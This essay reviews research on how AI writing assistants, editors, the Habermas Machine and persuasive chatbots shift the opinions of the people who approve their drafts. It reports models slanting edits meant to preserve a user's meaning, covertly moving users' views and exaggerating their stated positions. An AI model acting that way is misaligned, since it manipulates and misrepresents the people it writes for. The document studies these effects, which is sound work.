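People catch more switches when they hold a view strongly. In Strandberg and colleagues' two experiments, people's average confidence was 70 and 77 out of 100 for the answers they corrected, and 56 and 58 for those they accepted. Rieznik and colleagues conclude that it is almost impossible to trick someone about a view they hold very strongly. In the moral survey, however, people missed 31 percent of reversals even when they had chosen the most extreme answer and the switch had moved it to the other end of the scale.

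A strong view on the particular question helps people catch switches. In the Swedish election study, people who called themselves politically engaged were no better at catching them than others. In Argentina, government supporters were especially good at catching switches about welfare and economic policy, while opposition supporters caught more of those about corruption. A parent who has campaigned for smaller classes would probably notice the longer day, even if the other parents did not.

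Some people may also notice a switch and keep quiet. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, measured how far participants' pupils widened and found evidence of this. Rieznik and colleagues found that people were less confident in switched answers they had not corrected than in comparable answers they had actually given (74 points versus 80). But silence is unlikely to explain all the results, because people who had noticed the switch and were only being polite would have had little reason to give different answers a week later, as many of Strandberg and colleagues' participants did.

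Silent detection is a separate problem for the veto test. A ratifier who notices a change but approves anyway, perhaps because objecting feels awkward, still counts as approving. Making it easier to object would help that person, but not someone who didn't notice the change.

In most of these experiments, people also had no reason to suspect a trick. In *Depolarizing American voters*, Americans corrected 12 percent of the switches on a paper survey but 41 percent in a second experiment on a computer. People may have been more suspicious of the computer because they know computers malfunction, whereas they don't expect marks on paper to change. The two experiments also differed in other ways, such as the number of switches and whether people explained their answers aloud or in writing. If suspicion does matter, people who expect an AI system to make mistakes should catch more of them than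 people who have come to trust it.

Approving a law is also very different from judging unfamiliar text in a few seconds. Legislators can reread a bill for weeks, and its opponents will point out anything that departs from what its supporters promised. Someone who approves an AI-written letter alone has no opponent to point out such changes. Johansson and colleagues had no doubt that most of their participants would have spotted the switches if they had known to look for them, and Wu's participants never saw the two answers side by side while they wrote their justifications. A ratifier who reads the draft next to the original request would know to look for differences and could see both texts at once.

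## AI writing assistants and the opinions of the people who use them

A ratifier can compare a draft with their original request only if they made one. People who write with an AI assistant often start with a vague opinion and see its first suggestions while they are still working out what they think. They can reject or rewrite any of the text, so they have more control than a ratifier who can only say yes or no. But several experiments have found that a slanted assistant changes both what people write and the opinions they report afterwards.

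### A slanted autocomplete

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports the first large experiment of this kind. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided, and the rest used an editor that suggested the next sentence or two whenever they paused. Using instructions hidden from participants, the researchers had the editor's language model, GPT-3, argue for social media in one group and against it in the other.

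Independent judges labeled the opinion in each sentence. People whose assistant favored social media were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that it is good, and people whose assistant criticized it were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Haste explains part of this, since the effect was largest among people who finished in under 160 seconds. But people who took four to six minutes were still influenced about half as much as the fastest group. On average, participants wrote 63 percent of their sentences entirely by themselves.

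Everyone then answered a survey. Of the unaided writers, 35 percent said that social media is good for society, compared with 45 percent of those who had used the favorable assistant. Each assistant moved opinions by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. The assistants shifted the posts toward their views more than twice as much as they shifted the writers' opinions.

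Few people noticed the slant. Among those whose own view matched the assistant's, only 10 percent said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable. Among those who disagreed with it, 30 percent said so, but more than half still called the suggestions balanced. The division into these two groups is approximate because Jakesch and colleagues didn't record anyone's opinion beforehand. They asked people at the end what they had thought at the start, and the assistant had slightly shifted those answers too. The comparison with the unaided writers doesn't have this problem, because the researchers decided at random who got which assistant, if any.

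### Better baselines, and warnings that failed

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two follow-up experiments by Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues on 2,582 people. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education. One group received autocomplete suggestions in favor of testing, a second read the AI's arguments as a list and then wrote without help, and a third had neither.

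On a five-point scale, the people with autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than the unaided writers did. They also moved further than the people who had read the list of arguments. This suggests that the arguments alone do not explain the effect, although some people may have skimmed the list. About 30 percent of the autocomplete users accepted none of the suggested words, but their opinions shifted too.

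In the second experiment, researchers established a proper baseline by asking 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before the writing task. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. In one example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view" and the AI continued that the death penalty should be illegal because the Constitution prohibits cruel and unusual punishment. The opinions of people who saw such suggestions moved toward the AI's position, while the comparison group's opinions did not change. About three-quarters of the people with AI help thought the suggestions were "reasonable and balanced."

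The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

Warnings have worked better in other tasks. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes three experiments in which people classified items with advice from a biased AI. In the first two, people who knew that the AI made errors followed its bad recommendations less often. In the third, a warning didn't stop people from following bad advice while they had the AI's help, but they copied its bias less when they later worked alone. Warnings may work better for classification because a classification can be wrong, so a person who has been warned knows what to look for, whereas a one-sided suggestion about fracking may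 contain no errors.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured only short-term effects. Nobody knows whether the shifts in opinion last for months, or whether daily use of the same assistant would add to them.

### Edits that lean in one direction

The researchers in these experiments slanted the assistants on purpose. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models also slant text when told to keep "the user's voice and meaning." They gave nine models human-written texts on 13 disputed topics and asked the models either to turn an argument into a social media post or to improve an existing post. LinkedIn offered a similar feature for more than two years before dropping it in 2026.

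To measure the effect, Tsirtsis and colleagues scored the opinion in each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor). A program converted the text into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings. It then compared these numbers with the average for texts that people had labeled "in favor" and the average for those labeled "against." The closer a text was to the first average, the higher its score. They combined the scores of five such programs, giving the more accurate ones more weight. An edit that raises a post's score from 0.60 to 0.70 has a bias of +0.10.

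An invented post that begins "AI might be a useful tool for personalizing the education of students" illustrates the problem. The improved version begins "Let's embrace the potential of AI." The writer already leaned in favor of AI, but the improved version drops the caution in "might."

When Google's Gemma 3 improved posts, the average score moved toward "in favor" on every topic except atheism, where it moved toward "against." The other models mostly leaned the same way. If the models had only made each post clearer, favorable posts would have scored higher and hostile ones lower, leaving the average about the same. The opinions the models gave when asked only roughly predicted their edits (a correlation of 0.41). On atheism, the models gave favorable opinions when asked directly, but their edits made posts less favorable.

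The scoring is imperfect. The combined programs put about 87 percent of the original posts on the correct side, and no human readers judged the edited versions. But the scores changed in the expected direction when Tsirtsis and colleagues told the models to adopt various ideologies. For example, more conservative instructions weakened and even reversed the bias in favor of abortion.

An edit can also visibly change an argument. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked three models to revise student essays about self-driving cars. One student wrote that America was perhaps not ready for them "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons." Claude Haiku, which was supposed to fix only the grammar, changed this to "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits." The conclusion was still that America was not ready, but the reason now supported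 the opposite view. The model had also received an expert's comments on the essay, which may have encouraged it to change the content.

### An extra neighbor with a fixed opinion

A small bias could have a larger effect if many people read one another's edited posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues study this with a standard model of how opinions spread. In each round, everyone forms a new opinion by averaging their starting opinion with the opinions they read in other people's posts. The weight on the starting opinion, written *λ*, represents stubbornness.

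They add an AI that edits every post. If the writer's opinion is *x*, readers see

*mx* + (1 − *m*)*ν*,

where *ν* is the one opinion that the AI leaves unchanged and *m*, which is between 0 and 1, is the weight that the edit leaves on the writer's view.

We chose the numbers in this example. Three people start with opinions of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7. Each gives 20 percent weight to their starting opinion and 40 percent to each of the other two people's posts. The AI keeps 75 percent of the writer's opinion and mixes in 25 percent of a fixed opinion of 0.8. If the writer's opinion is 0.4, the post therefore expresses an opinion of 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.5.

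| Person | Starting opinion | First post after the AI's edit | Final opinion without the AI | Final opinion with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.1 | 0.275 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Ben | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Carla | 0.7 | 0.725 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Without the AI, the three people's opinions become more alike, but the average stays at 0.4. When the AI edits their posts, the first edits raise the average post by only 0.1, but the average opinion eventually rises from 0.4 to 0.6, so the group goes from leaning against the proposal to leaning in favor of it.

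Ben's opinion after the first round shows how this happens:

0.2 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.48.

The terms are, in order, Ben's starting opinion, Ana's, Carla's and the AI's. The last term would be the same if Ben also listened to a fourth person whose opinion was always 0.8, which is why Tsirtsis and colleagues call the AI an "invisible neighbor". The AI's influence accumulates because people whose opinions have already shifted write new posts, and the AI edits those too. The average opinion goes from 0.40 to 0.48, 0.53 and 0.56 in the first three rounds and settles at 0.60.

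If everyone is equally stubborn and everyone's total influence on others is the same, the final change in the average equals the average bias of the first edits multiplied by

(1 − *λ*) / [*λ* + (1 − *λ*)(1 − *m*)].

Here the multiplier is 0.8 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25), or 2. If the three people instead gave 60 percent of the weight to their starting opinions, the multiplier would be 0.57, so the network would reduce the bias and the average would rise by less than 0.06.

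Tsirtsis and colleagues measured the bias in the edits but only simulated its spread. They used real follower networks, including one of about 80,000 Twitter users, and estimated the biases from the edited posts, but they invented the users' starting opinions and stubbornness. In simulations where Gemma 3 edited every post on abortion by 60 percent of the users, the average opinion moved by up to 8.9 times the average bias of a single round of edits.

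That figure depends on assumptions that nobody has tested on a real platform. In the simulation, users accept every edit, and readers take the edited post as the writer's true opinion. Real readers might discount enthusiastic posts once they learn that an AI edits them. The model also leaves out any effect of the suggestions on the writer.

### How drafting can influence without arguing

A chatbot that argues for a position gives the user something to argue against, while autocomplete only offers to finish the sentence. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how autocomplete affects the way people write. They interviewed 19 people while replaying recordings of their writing sessions, and analyzed 1,291 sessions from Jakesch and colleagues' experiment.

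The assistant's first advantage is that it supplies a version before the writer has one. Suggestions appeared when people paused to think, and reading them interrupted that thinking. People began to judge whether they agreed with the sentence on the screen instead of working out what they believed, which made suggestions much easier to accept. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted a series of criticisms because "they weren't wrong." The ratifier in the agenda-setter model likewise accepts proposals that it would never have chosen.

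The assistant also influences which considerations people write about. When people saw at least one suggestion on a topic, such as addiction, the odds that the topic appeared in their essay were about four times as high as when they saw none. The odds were still 1.65 times as high when Bhat and colleagues counted only the words that people wrote themselves. Part of this association may come from writers influencing the suggestions, because the assistant continued whatever they had started. But people randomly assigned the critical assistant also wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people assigned the favorable one. Some people who rejected a suggestion wrote a rebuttal, which kept them on the assistant's topic.

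This kind of influence is hard to classify. Social media addiction is a real problem, and someone who thinks about it for five minutes may have good reason to view social media less favorably. But an assistant that mentions only the harms gives the writer one-sided reasons, even if every suggestion is true.

Finally, the assistant writes as the user, so a suggestion such as "In my view the death penalty should be illegal" becomes the user's own statement once the user accepts it. People may infer their opinions partly from what they have written, as Strandberg and colleagues suggested about choice blindness. They may also adjust their opinions to avoid contradicting themselves, or find the assistant's arguments easier to remember. Williams-Ceci and colleagues did not design their experiments to separate these explanations.

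Throughout, people felt in control because they could always reject the suggestions. One of Bhat and colleagues' participants noticed drifting away from a neutral position but wasn't worried, because "if I disagreed with it, I could take it back." This participant was applying the veto test to their own opinions, where it has the same weakness, because the suggestions may already have changed what the person disagrees with.

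### What writers accept as their own opinion

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, studied a situation closer to ordinary drafting and approval. In their main study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs giving their opinions on political proposals. An AI then wrote its own version based on the person's paragraph, bullet points or numerical rating, and the person could edit it until it reflected their view.

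People edited the AI's version only 23 percent of the time, and preferred it to their own paragraph in 63 percent of cases. In about half of those cases, they said it reflected their opinion better. But other people, who didn't know an AI was involved, thought the AI versions made the writers sound 4 to 5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, and about 8 points more confident. Most writers had said they didn't want an AI to make their political views seem more extreme.

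The result shows that people can sincerely endorse a text that has an effect they say they don't want. The gap doesn't prove that the AI version was wrong, since a person's own paragraph may express their view poorly. Röttger and colleagues did not test whether writers changed their opinions afterwards.

Warning writers about these effects made no reliable difference, and neither did instructing the AI to preserve their position. Generating several versions and picking the one predicted to be closest to the writer's own stance cut the exaggeration by more than half, but the share of writers who preferred the AI version fell from 59 to 49 percent. A developer who judges an assistant by how often users accept its drafts would therefore have a reason to keep the exaggeration.

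AI help can also make people sound more neutral. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness. Neutral essays were 69 percent more common among people who had an AI write much of the text than among people who had no AI. Röttger and colleagues may have found a different result because they gave the AI the writer's position, while someone who just asks for an essay may never mention their own. The heavy users also chose to rely on the AI, so they may already have had weaker opinions. They said their essays were less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as people who wrote without help.

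A draft can misrepresent someone without changing their mind. In *When History Overrides Intent*, 11 of the people who sent the AI's suspension letter said that in the end they wanted to cancel.

### Governments that draft with AI

Some governments have begun to use AI to draft laws and regulations. In April 2025, the United Arab Emirates announced a new office that would use AI to help write legislation and suggest changes to existing laws. In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to draft regulations, and had already used AI on an aviation rule it had not yet published. In both cases, officials would still decide what to adopt.

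No one appears to have published a measurement of how AI drafts affect these officials' views. The announcements describe plans and hopes for faster work, but not what officials wanted before they read a draft or whether they would have approved a different one.

The closest evidence from a working institution comes from scientific peer review. Abdulhai and colleagues compared reviews of about 9,000 papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference in 2026. A detection program had classified one review of each paper as entirely human-written and another as entirely AI-written. The AI reviews gave scores a full point higher on average and put less weight on a paper's clarity and significance. The reviewers were experts who could have changed the text, and the conference prohibited AI-generated reviews. But some may barely have read what they submitted, so the comparison doesn't show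 that the AI changed their opinions.

Officials should be better protected from an AI assistant's influence than the participants in the writing experiments were, because they know their subject, lawyers and colleagues check their work, and the public can comment on most proposed US regulations. But a regulation contains many small choices about definitions, thresholds and exceptions. An official with firm views on airline safety may have no opinion about most of these until they read the draft and adopt its position.

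## An AI that drafts statements for groups to endorse: the Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, a system that drafts statements for a group, whereas writing assistants draft for one person at a time. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. The members of each group never spoke to one another. They gave the system their opinions in private, and it tried to write a statement that all of them would endorse. The researchers asked people for their opinions both before and after the system wrote anything.

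Tessler and colleagues named the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In their summary, he held that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement.

### How the machine drafts a statement

A group usually had five members and spent about 15 minutes on each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

1. Each member privately wrote an opinion, 65 words long on average.
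2. A language model used the opinions to write 16 candidate statements.
3. A second model, the reward model, predicted how each member would rank the 16 candidates.
4. A program counted the predicted rankings as votes and picked a winner. The machine repeated this process so that the group had several winners to compare.
5. The members ranked those statements themselves, and the top one went back to the group.
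6. Each member privately wrote a critique of it. The machine used the critiques to produce revised statements, and the members ranked those too.
7. The members chose between the best original statement and the best revised one.

The reward model gives each candidate a score for each person, based on that person's written opinion. If statement A scores *a* and statement B scores *b*, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is

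1 / (1 + *e*^(*b* − *a*)).

Equal scores mean a 50 percent chance, and a lead of one point means 73 percent. Tessler and colleagues trained this model on rankings by earlier participants, and trained the language model on statements that earlier participants had rated highly.

The program counts the votes with the Schulze method, which compares the candidates in pairs. A candidate that beats every other one wins. If there is none, the result depends on how strong the victories were. Near-identical candidates don't split the vote. In this invented example, the reward model has predicted how five people would rank three statements.

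| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Lower the voting age | Try it in local elections | Keep it at 18 |
| One | Try it in local elections | Lower the voting age | Keep it at 18 |
| Two | Keep it at 18 | Try it in local elections | Lower the voting age |

The local trial wins because it beats each of the others by three votes to two, although it is the first choice of only one person. If the language model had not written the trial statement, lowering the voting age would have won by three votes to two. Even if the count is fair, the result depends on which candidates the language model writes. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the machine had no special way of ensuring varied candidates beyond avoiding exact duplicates.

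### A drafter that selects for approval

The Habermas Machine's designers trained it only to produce statements that people would endorse. Unlike a superintendent with a school budget to pass, it has no proposal of its own. When the designers removed parts of the system to see which mattered, they found that the simulated election contributed most to high endorsement.

The drafter has no incentive to push a group toward a policy of its own, but the group's approval is weak evidence that the statement reflects what its members wanted beforehand. A candidate statement can win the simulated election because it matches what people already think or because its wording will persuade them. The reward model cannot distinguish these cases because it learned from rankings people gave after reading the statements.

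*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will*, a 2025 paper, points out that the machine infers people's preferences among statements rather than collecting them directly. Members later cast real votes, but only on the winners of the simulated elections. If a group ranks four statements, its members never see the other 60 candidates.

### What people thought of the statements

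Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators by recruiting 75 groups of six and making one member of each the mediator. The mediators had training and could earn a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56 percent of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers accounted for length. A separate panel of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view.

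The critiques helped too. In three further sets of groups, with 1,692 people in total, members preferred the revised statement to the original 64 to 68 percent of the time. They might have preferred it just because it came later and they had put more work into it. The researchers therefore had another 245 people write critiques and then compare statements the machine had written with and without access to them. The groups ranked the statements written with the critiques higher. This is good evidence that the critiques brought the draft closer to people's views, as a ratifier would hope, but it doesn't rule out that the draft also changed those views.

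### How opinions changed

Before and after each session, participants rated how much they agreed with a position on each question, such as "Taxes are too high." Tessler and colleagues measured a group's agreement by the gap between the percentage of members who agreed and the percentage who disagreed. If four members of a group agree and one disagrees, the gap is 80 minus 20, or 60 points.

In the three main sets of groups, the gap grew by 6 to 9 points on average. In a group of five, one person changing sides moves the gap by 40 points, so the average increase is about the same as one person joining the majority in every fifth group. In one set, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23 to 39 percent.

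People said their view had moved closer to the group's in 30 percent of cases and had not changed in 60 percent. But in 67 percent of cases, they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their original opinion did. So in at least a quarter of cases, people reported no change but still preferred the machine's text to their own. The machine may have put their view better than they had, or their view may have changed without their noticing.

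#### The citizens' assembly

A citizens' assembly brings together ordinary people, chosen to reflect the wider population, to discuss public policy. Tessler and colleagues held one online in April and May 2023, with 200 people whom the nonprofit Sortition Foundation had recruited to match the UK population. The participants met for an hour a week for three weeks and heard no expert testimony. Every group discussed the same nine questions, so the researchers could see whether opinions in separate groups moved in the same direction. They found some evidence of this on five of the nine.

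| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Change asylum policy to make it easier to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net-zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is strong for prisons and asylum and weaker for the other three. Opinions on Brexit did not change. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33 to 41 percent, but that could have been chance. The shift on asylum was enough to turn a minority position into a narrow majority by the end of the session.

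### Learning or steering?

Tessler and colleagues conclude that the deliberation helped shared views emerge. On this account, the statements let people learn from one another's arguments. Another possible explanation is steering, in which a text selected to win approval shifted people's views toward its position, whatever the merits of its arguments.

The most useful comparison involved 372 people who read and rated one another's opinions but never saw a group statement. Agreement in their groups did not rise, so reading other members' arguments was not enough to increase agreement, and something about the drafting process did so in the other groups. This counts against the simplest version of the learning account, but one clear summary may teach people more than several hasty paragraphs. These participants also wrote no critiques, so they may have thought less about the question.

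An exploratory analysis found similar convergence after human mediation, in the rounds where the group preferred the human's statement. The effect may therefore have little to do with AI. But the human mediators were also writing to win approval, so, like the machine, they could have taught people or steered them.

Some of the evidence goes against steering. The researchers used a program to score how far each text leaned for or against a position, and estimated how much weight each statement gave to the minority. The minority made up 29 percent of a group on average, and received 29 percent of the weight in the original statements and 36 percent in the revised ones. If people had simply moved toward the statements, average opinion should have stayed the same or shifted slightly toward the minority, but it shifted toward the majority. The majority grew in 29 to 32 percent of rounds and the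 minority in 20 to 26 percent. However, people may have responded to what they learned from a statement about the rest of the group as well as to its position.

The researchers also tested for steering directly by checking whether assembly groups that saw more statements leaning toward "agree" moved further in that direction. They found no statistically significant link. The estimated effect was 0.11 with a standard error of 0.07, so the data are consistent with no effect but also with one about twice as large as the estimate. The scoring program was also imprecise (its scores for people's own opinions had a correlation of 0.64 with their ratings), and imprecise measurement tends to hide real effects. Comparing groups also cannot detect a slant that is equally strong in all of them, which is possible here because every group had the same drafter.

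The shifts were toward both easier asylum and more national pride, so they don't seem to reflect a consistent political bias in the AI. But all five were toward agreeing with the position, and when Tsirtsis and colleagues had language models edit posts, most of those edits also leaned "in favor." The models and tasks were different, so this may be a coincidence.

### The missing experiment

An experiment with deliberately slanted drafts would distinguish learning from steering. Researchers could randomly assign groups to two versions of the machine, one instructed to lean toward a proposal and the other to lean against it. Both versions would pick the candidate statements with the highest predicted endorsement. If the two sets of groups ended up with different opinions but endorsed their statements equally strongly, much of that approval would depend on the drafter. If the groups voted down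 the slanted statements or corrected them through their critiques, the procedure would have protected the groups from steering.

It would also help to show some groups a statement based on another group's opinions. Their members could not learn one another's views from it, so any convergence would have to come from the text.

No one appears to have published an experiment that deliberately slants a mediator of this kind, although one would not be hard to run. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Democrats and Republicans each chatted with a liberal, conservative or neutral model without knowing which it was. Tsirtsis and colleagues traced an anti-abortion bias in claims written by the chatbot Grok to a single guideline in its instructions.

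The closest later evidence comes from *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), which reports two studies with 879 people. Groups of three discussed how to divide real charity donations, usually with an AI facilitating. The AI did not significantly increase consensus, but participants preferred the discussions that included it, even though it measurably steered the groups. Participants' satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to whether a mediator has influenced the outcome.

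*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) describes people who thought through an issue with an AI before they met as a group. During the group discussion, the distance between a group's most extreme members shrank by 0.56 points, compared with 0.37 in the control groups. The AI had also changed people's opinions before the discussion started, and the researchers say this could be due to either constructive reflection or "undesirable AI steering."

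### What the critics object to

Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that deliberation should help people work out what to want by giving one another reasons in public. The Habermas Machine treats their preferences as formed elsewhere and calculates which text will satisfy them. Participants write twice and evaluate twice, always alone, and never have to answer anyone. The experimental results strengthen this objection, because participants' preferences changed during the process and nobody could question the person whose argument had changed them.

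Palomo Hernández also objects to who sets the agenda. A language model generated the questions from 175 examples written by the researchers, who then removed questions that seemed likely to provoke offensive comments. This is a form of option construction, but it is easy to fix because, as Palomo Hernández accepts, a group could choose its own questions and still use the machine.

The objection to the machine's goal is harder to answer. According to Palomo Hernández, Habermas thought that people must be open to agreement but need not reach it, whereas the machine fails if it ends without an agreed statement. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but sees problems with an AI that generates consensus. The problems concern the nature of the agreement, its moral inclusivity, the kind of rationality built into the system, and people's practical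 autonomy.

The designers' partial answer is that a group statement can record disagreement as well as agreement. People may also endorse a statement because they think the process was fair. But this makes endorsement even harder to interpret, because someone can accept an outcome without wanting it. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 181 people in which an AI-built display of other participants' experiences made decisions seem more legitimate to people, even though the decisions went against their stated preferences.

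### Benefits and limits, according to the designers

In their 2026 discussion, Tessler and colleagues see scale as the machine's main benefit. A human mediator can handle five opinions but not a thousand. The machine could divide 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, write a statement for each table, and then look for common ground among groups of tables. Residents could inspect the statements at each stage. They could also inspect the voting rule, and a community could change it, for example to give minorities more weight.

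They acknowledge several risks. In a large and varied group, selecting for endorsement might produce short, bland statements that almost nobody objects to. With 1,000 opinions, it would be hard to check whether a statement was based on views that anyone had expressed. The reward model may predict less accurately for people who write in nonstandard English or struggle to explain themselves, which would make their simulated votes wrong. Participants might also learn to misstate their opinions to sway the result. One remedy they suggest is to show participants the machine's predictions about them and let them correct the mistakes.

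Tessler and colleagues write that AI should not "manipulate participants into agreement." They also report that participants almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. That is only mildly reassuring, since people who used slanted writing assistants also felt in control.

In *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Zaghouani (2026) draws on these criticisms and concludes that endorsement alone is not enough to judge a deliberation. Zaghouani credits Oleart and Palomo Hernández with the criticism that treating technology as the solution replaces people's political agency with optimized text. Zaghouani proposes that humans keep a veto over the final statement and that the system trace each clause to the contributions behind it. The system would test a link by removing a contribution, rewriting the clause and checking what changed.

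Nobody has yet tested the proposal with real groups. Tracing clauses could expose influence that a veto would miss. If a clause stayed the same no matter which contributions the system removed, it might have come from the machine.

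## Persuasion by the drafter: legislators' letters and chatbots

The Habermas Machine and the writing assistants influence people through the text they offer. Many drafters also argue for their text, and an official who is unsure about an AI-written regulation can ask the AI to defend it. Researchers have measured how much such arguments persuade people, first with the help of sitting politicians and more recently with chatbots.

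### Letters from state legislators

In *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes*, Broockman and Butler (2017) report two experiments with eight Democratic legislators from one Midwestern state, who let the researchers randomize the content of their official letters to constituents. The researchers picked each legislator's four positions that seemed least popular and asked voters in the district for their opinions on them. Voters then got letters only about policies they opposed or had no opinion on. In the week after the letters arrived, the researchers asked for voters' opinions again in a seemingly unrelated telephone survey.

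The first experiment, in 2013, involved one legislator and 1,146 voters. About half got a letter stating the legislator's position with a short argument for it, and the rest got nothing. Broockman and Butler re-interviewed 395 of the voters and scored each opinion 0 if the voter disagreed with the legislator, 0.5 if the voter was undecided and 1 if the voter agreed. The letter raised the average score by 0.063, and the share of voters who agreed by 6.5 percentage points.

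Those voters may have found the argument convincing, or just learned where their legislator stood. The second experiment, in 2014, was designed to separate these explanations, with seven more legislators and 17 issues, including the minimum wage, school vouchers and marijuana. Some voters got a letter that took no position. Others got one that stated a position and gave almost no reason for it. In the short letter supporting a state-run pension plan, for example, the legislator wrote only that workers should have such a system and that it would benefit many families. A longer version described the success of the state's existing plan for public employees and said that fewer than half of Americans had any retirement savings.

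The short letter raised the average score by 0.039. The long letter raised it by 0.022, but both that increase and the difference between the two letters could have been due to chance. The longer arguments may have helped a little, but there is no evidence that they did.

These averages include people who threw the letter away. Only about 60 percent remembered getting one, and the letters made people 11 to 14 percentage points more likely to know the legislator's position. The effect on voters who took in the message was therefore probably several times larger.

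Legislators also did not appear to lose approval by disagreeing with their constituents. Voters who got a letter supporting a policy they opposed rated their legislator no lower than those whose letter took no position. Broockman and Butler could rule out a fall in approval of more than about 0.03 on a 0-to-1 scale. Personal loyalty can't easily explain this, because only 20 percent of the voters whose letter took no position had heard of their legislator. Butler expects larger effects for a president or a member of Congress, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Politicians have power to change voters' minds, study shows*, but these experiments did not test that.

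Broockman and Butler's results don't explain why voters adopted the positions. Voters may reasonably have assumed that a legislator who works on pensions knows more about the subject than they do. But an endorsement is informative only if the endorser would have opposed a bad plan, as with the think tanks in Kim and colleagues' example. So voters learn something from a legislator's support for a bill, but less if the legislator wrote it. Their approval depends on the drafter, and it is hard to say how much of it is justified.

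### Meeting a member of Congress

In *Field experiment evidence of substantive, attributional, and behavioral persuasion*, Minozzi, Neblo and colleagues (2015) tested what happens when constituents can ask a politician questions, which a letter doesn't allow. In 2006, 12 members of the US House of Representatives held 19 online town halls on immigration, with about 20 constituents at each. In 2008, Senator Carl Levin held one for 175 people on the treatment of suspected terrorists. Constituents typed questions and the politician answered aloud. A comparison group read the same nonpartisan background material but did not attend.

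A week later, people who attended the House members' sessions were 14 points closer, on a 100-point scale, to their representative's position on a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants. They moved only 3 points on levels of legal immigration, which hardly came up, and that shift could have been chance. Levin moved people by about 9 points on waterboarding, a result on the edge of statistical significance, and had no clear effect on their views about closing the Guantánamo prison, which nobody discussed.

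Trust in the politicians rose by 10 to 12 points, and the share of people who intended to vote for them rose about as much. Approval of Levin was 11 points higher a week after the session but only 5 points higher after three months, by which time the difference could have been due to chance.

The meetings appeared to move opinions further than the letters did, but this is poor evidence that arguing works better than announcing a position. Minozzi and colleagues estimated the effect on people who attended, all of them paid volunteers, while Broockman and Butler averaged over everyone on the mailing list. The results on undiscussed topics show that attendees hadn't simply come to agree with a politician they liked about everything. But they heard the politician's position and the arguments for it at the same time, so either could have moved them.

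### Chatbots on candidates and a ballot measure

A member of Congress can hold only a limited number of town halls, but a chatbot can talk to any number of people at once. Lin and colleagues tested chatbots as campaigners around several real votes, and Vargiu and Nai (2025) describe the results in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. Before the 2024 presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that promoted either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

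The conversations raised support for the promoted candidate by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. Among people who initially supported the other candidate, Trump supporters shifted almost 4 points toward Harris and Harris supporters more than 2 points toward Trump, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*. For comparison, Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising changes vote choices by less than one percentage point. About a third of the chatbots' effect remained a month later.

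In the experiment closest to a ratifier's decision, the chatbots moved opinions on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs by roughly 10 to 14 points. Most voters had probably thought much less about psychedelics than about Donald Trump, so this fits the evidence that weak opinions are easier to move. But the chatbots also moved ratings of candidates by about 10 points in Canada and Poland, where voters presumably knew the candidates well, so unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation.

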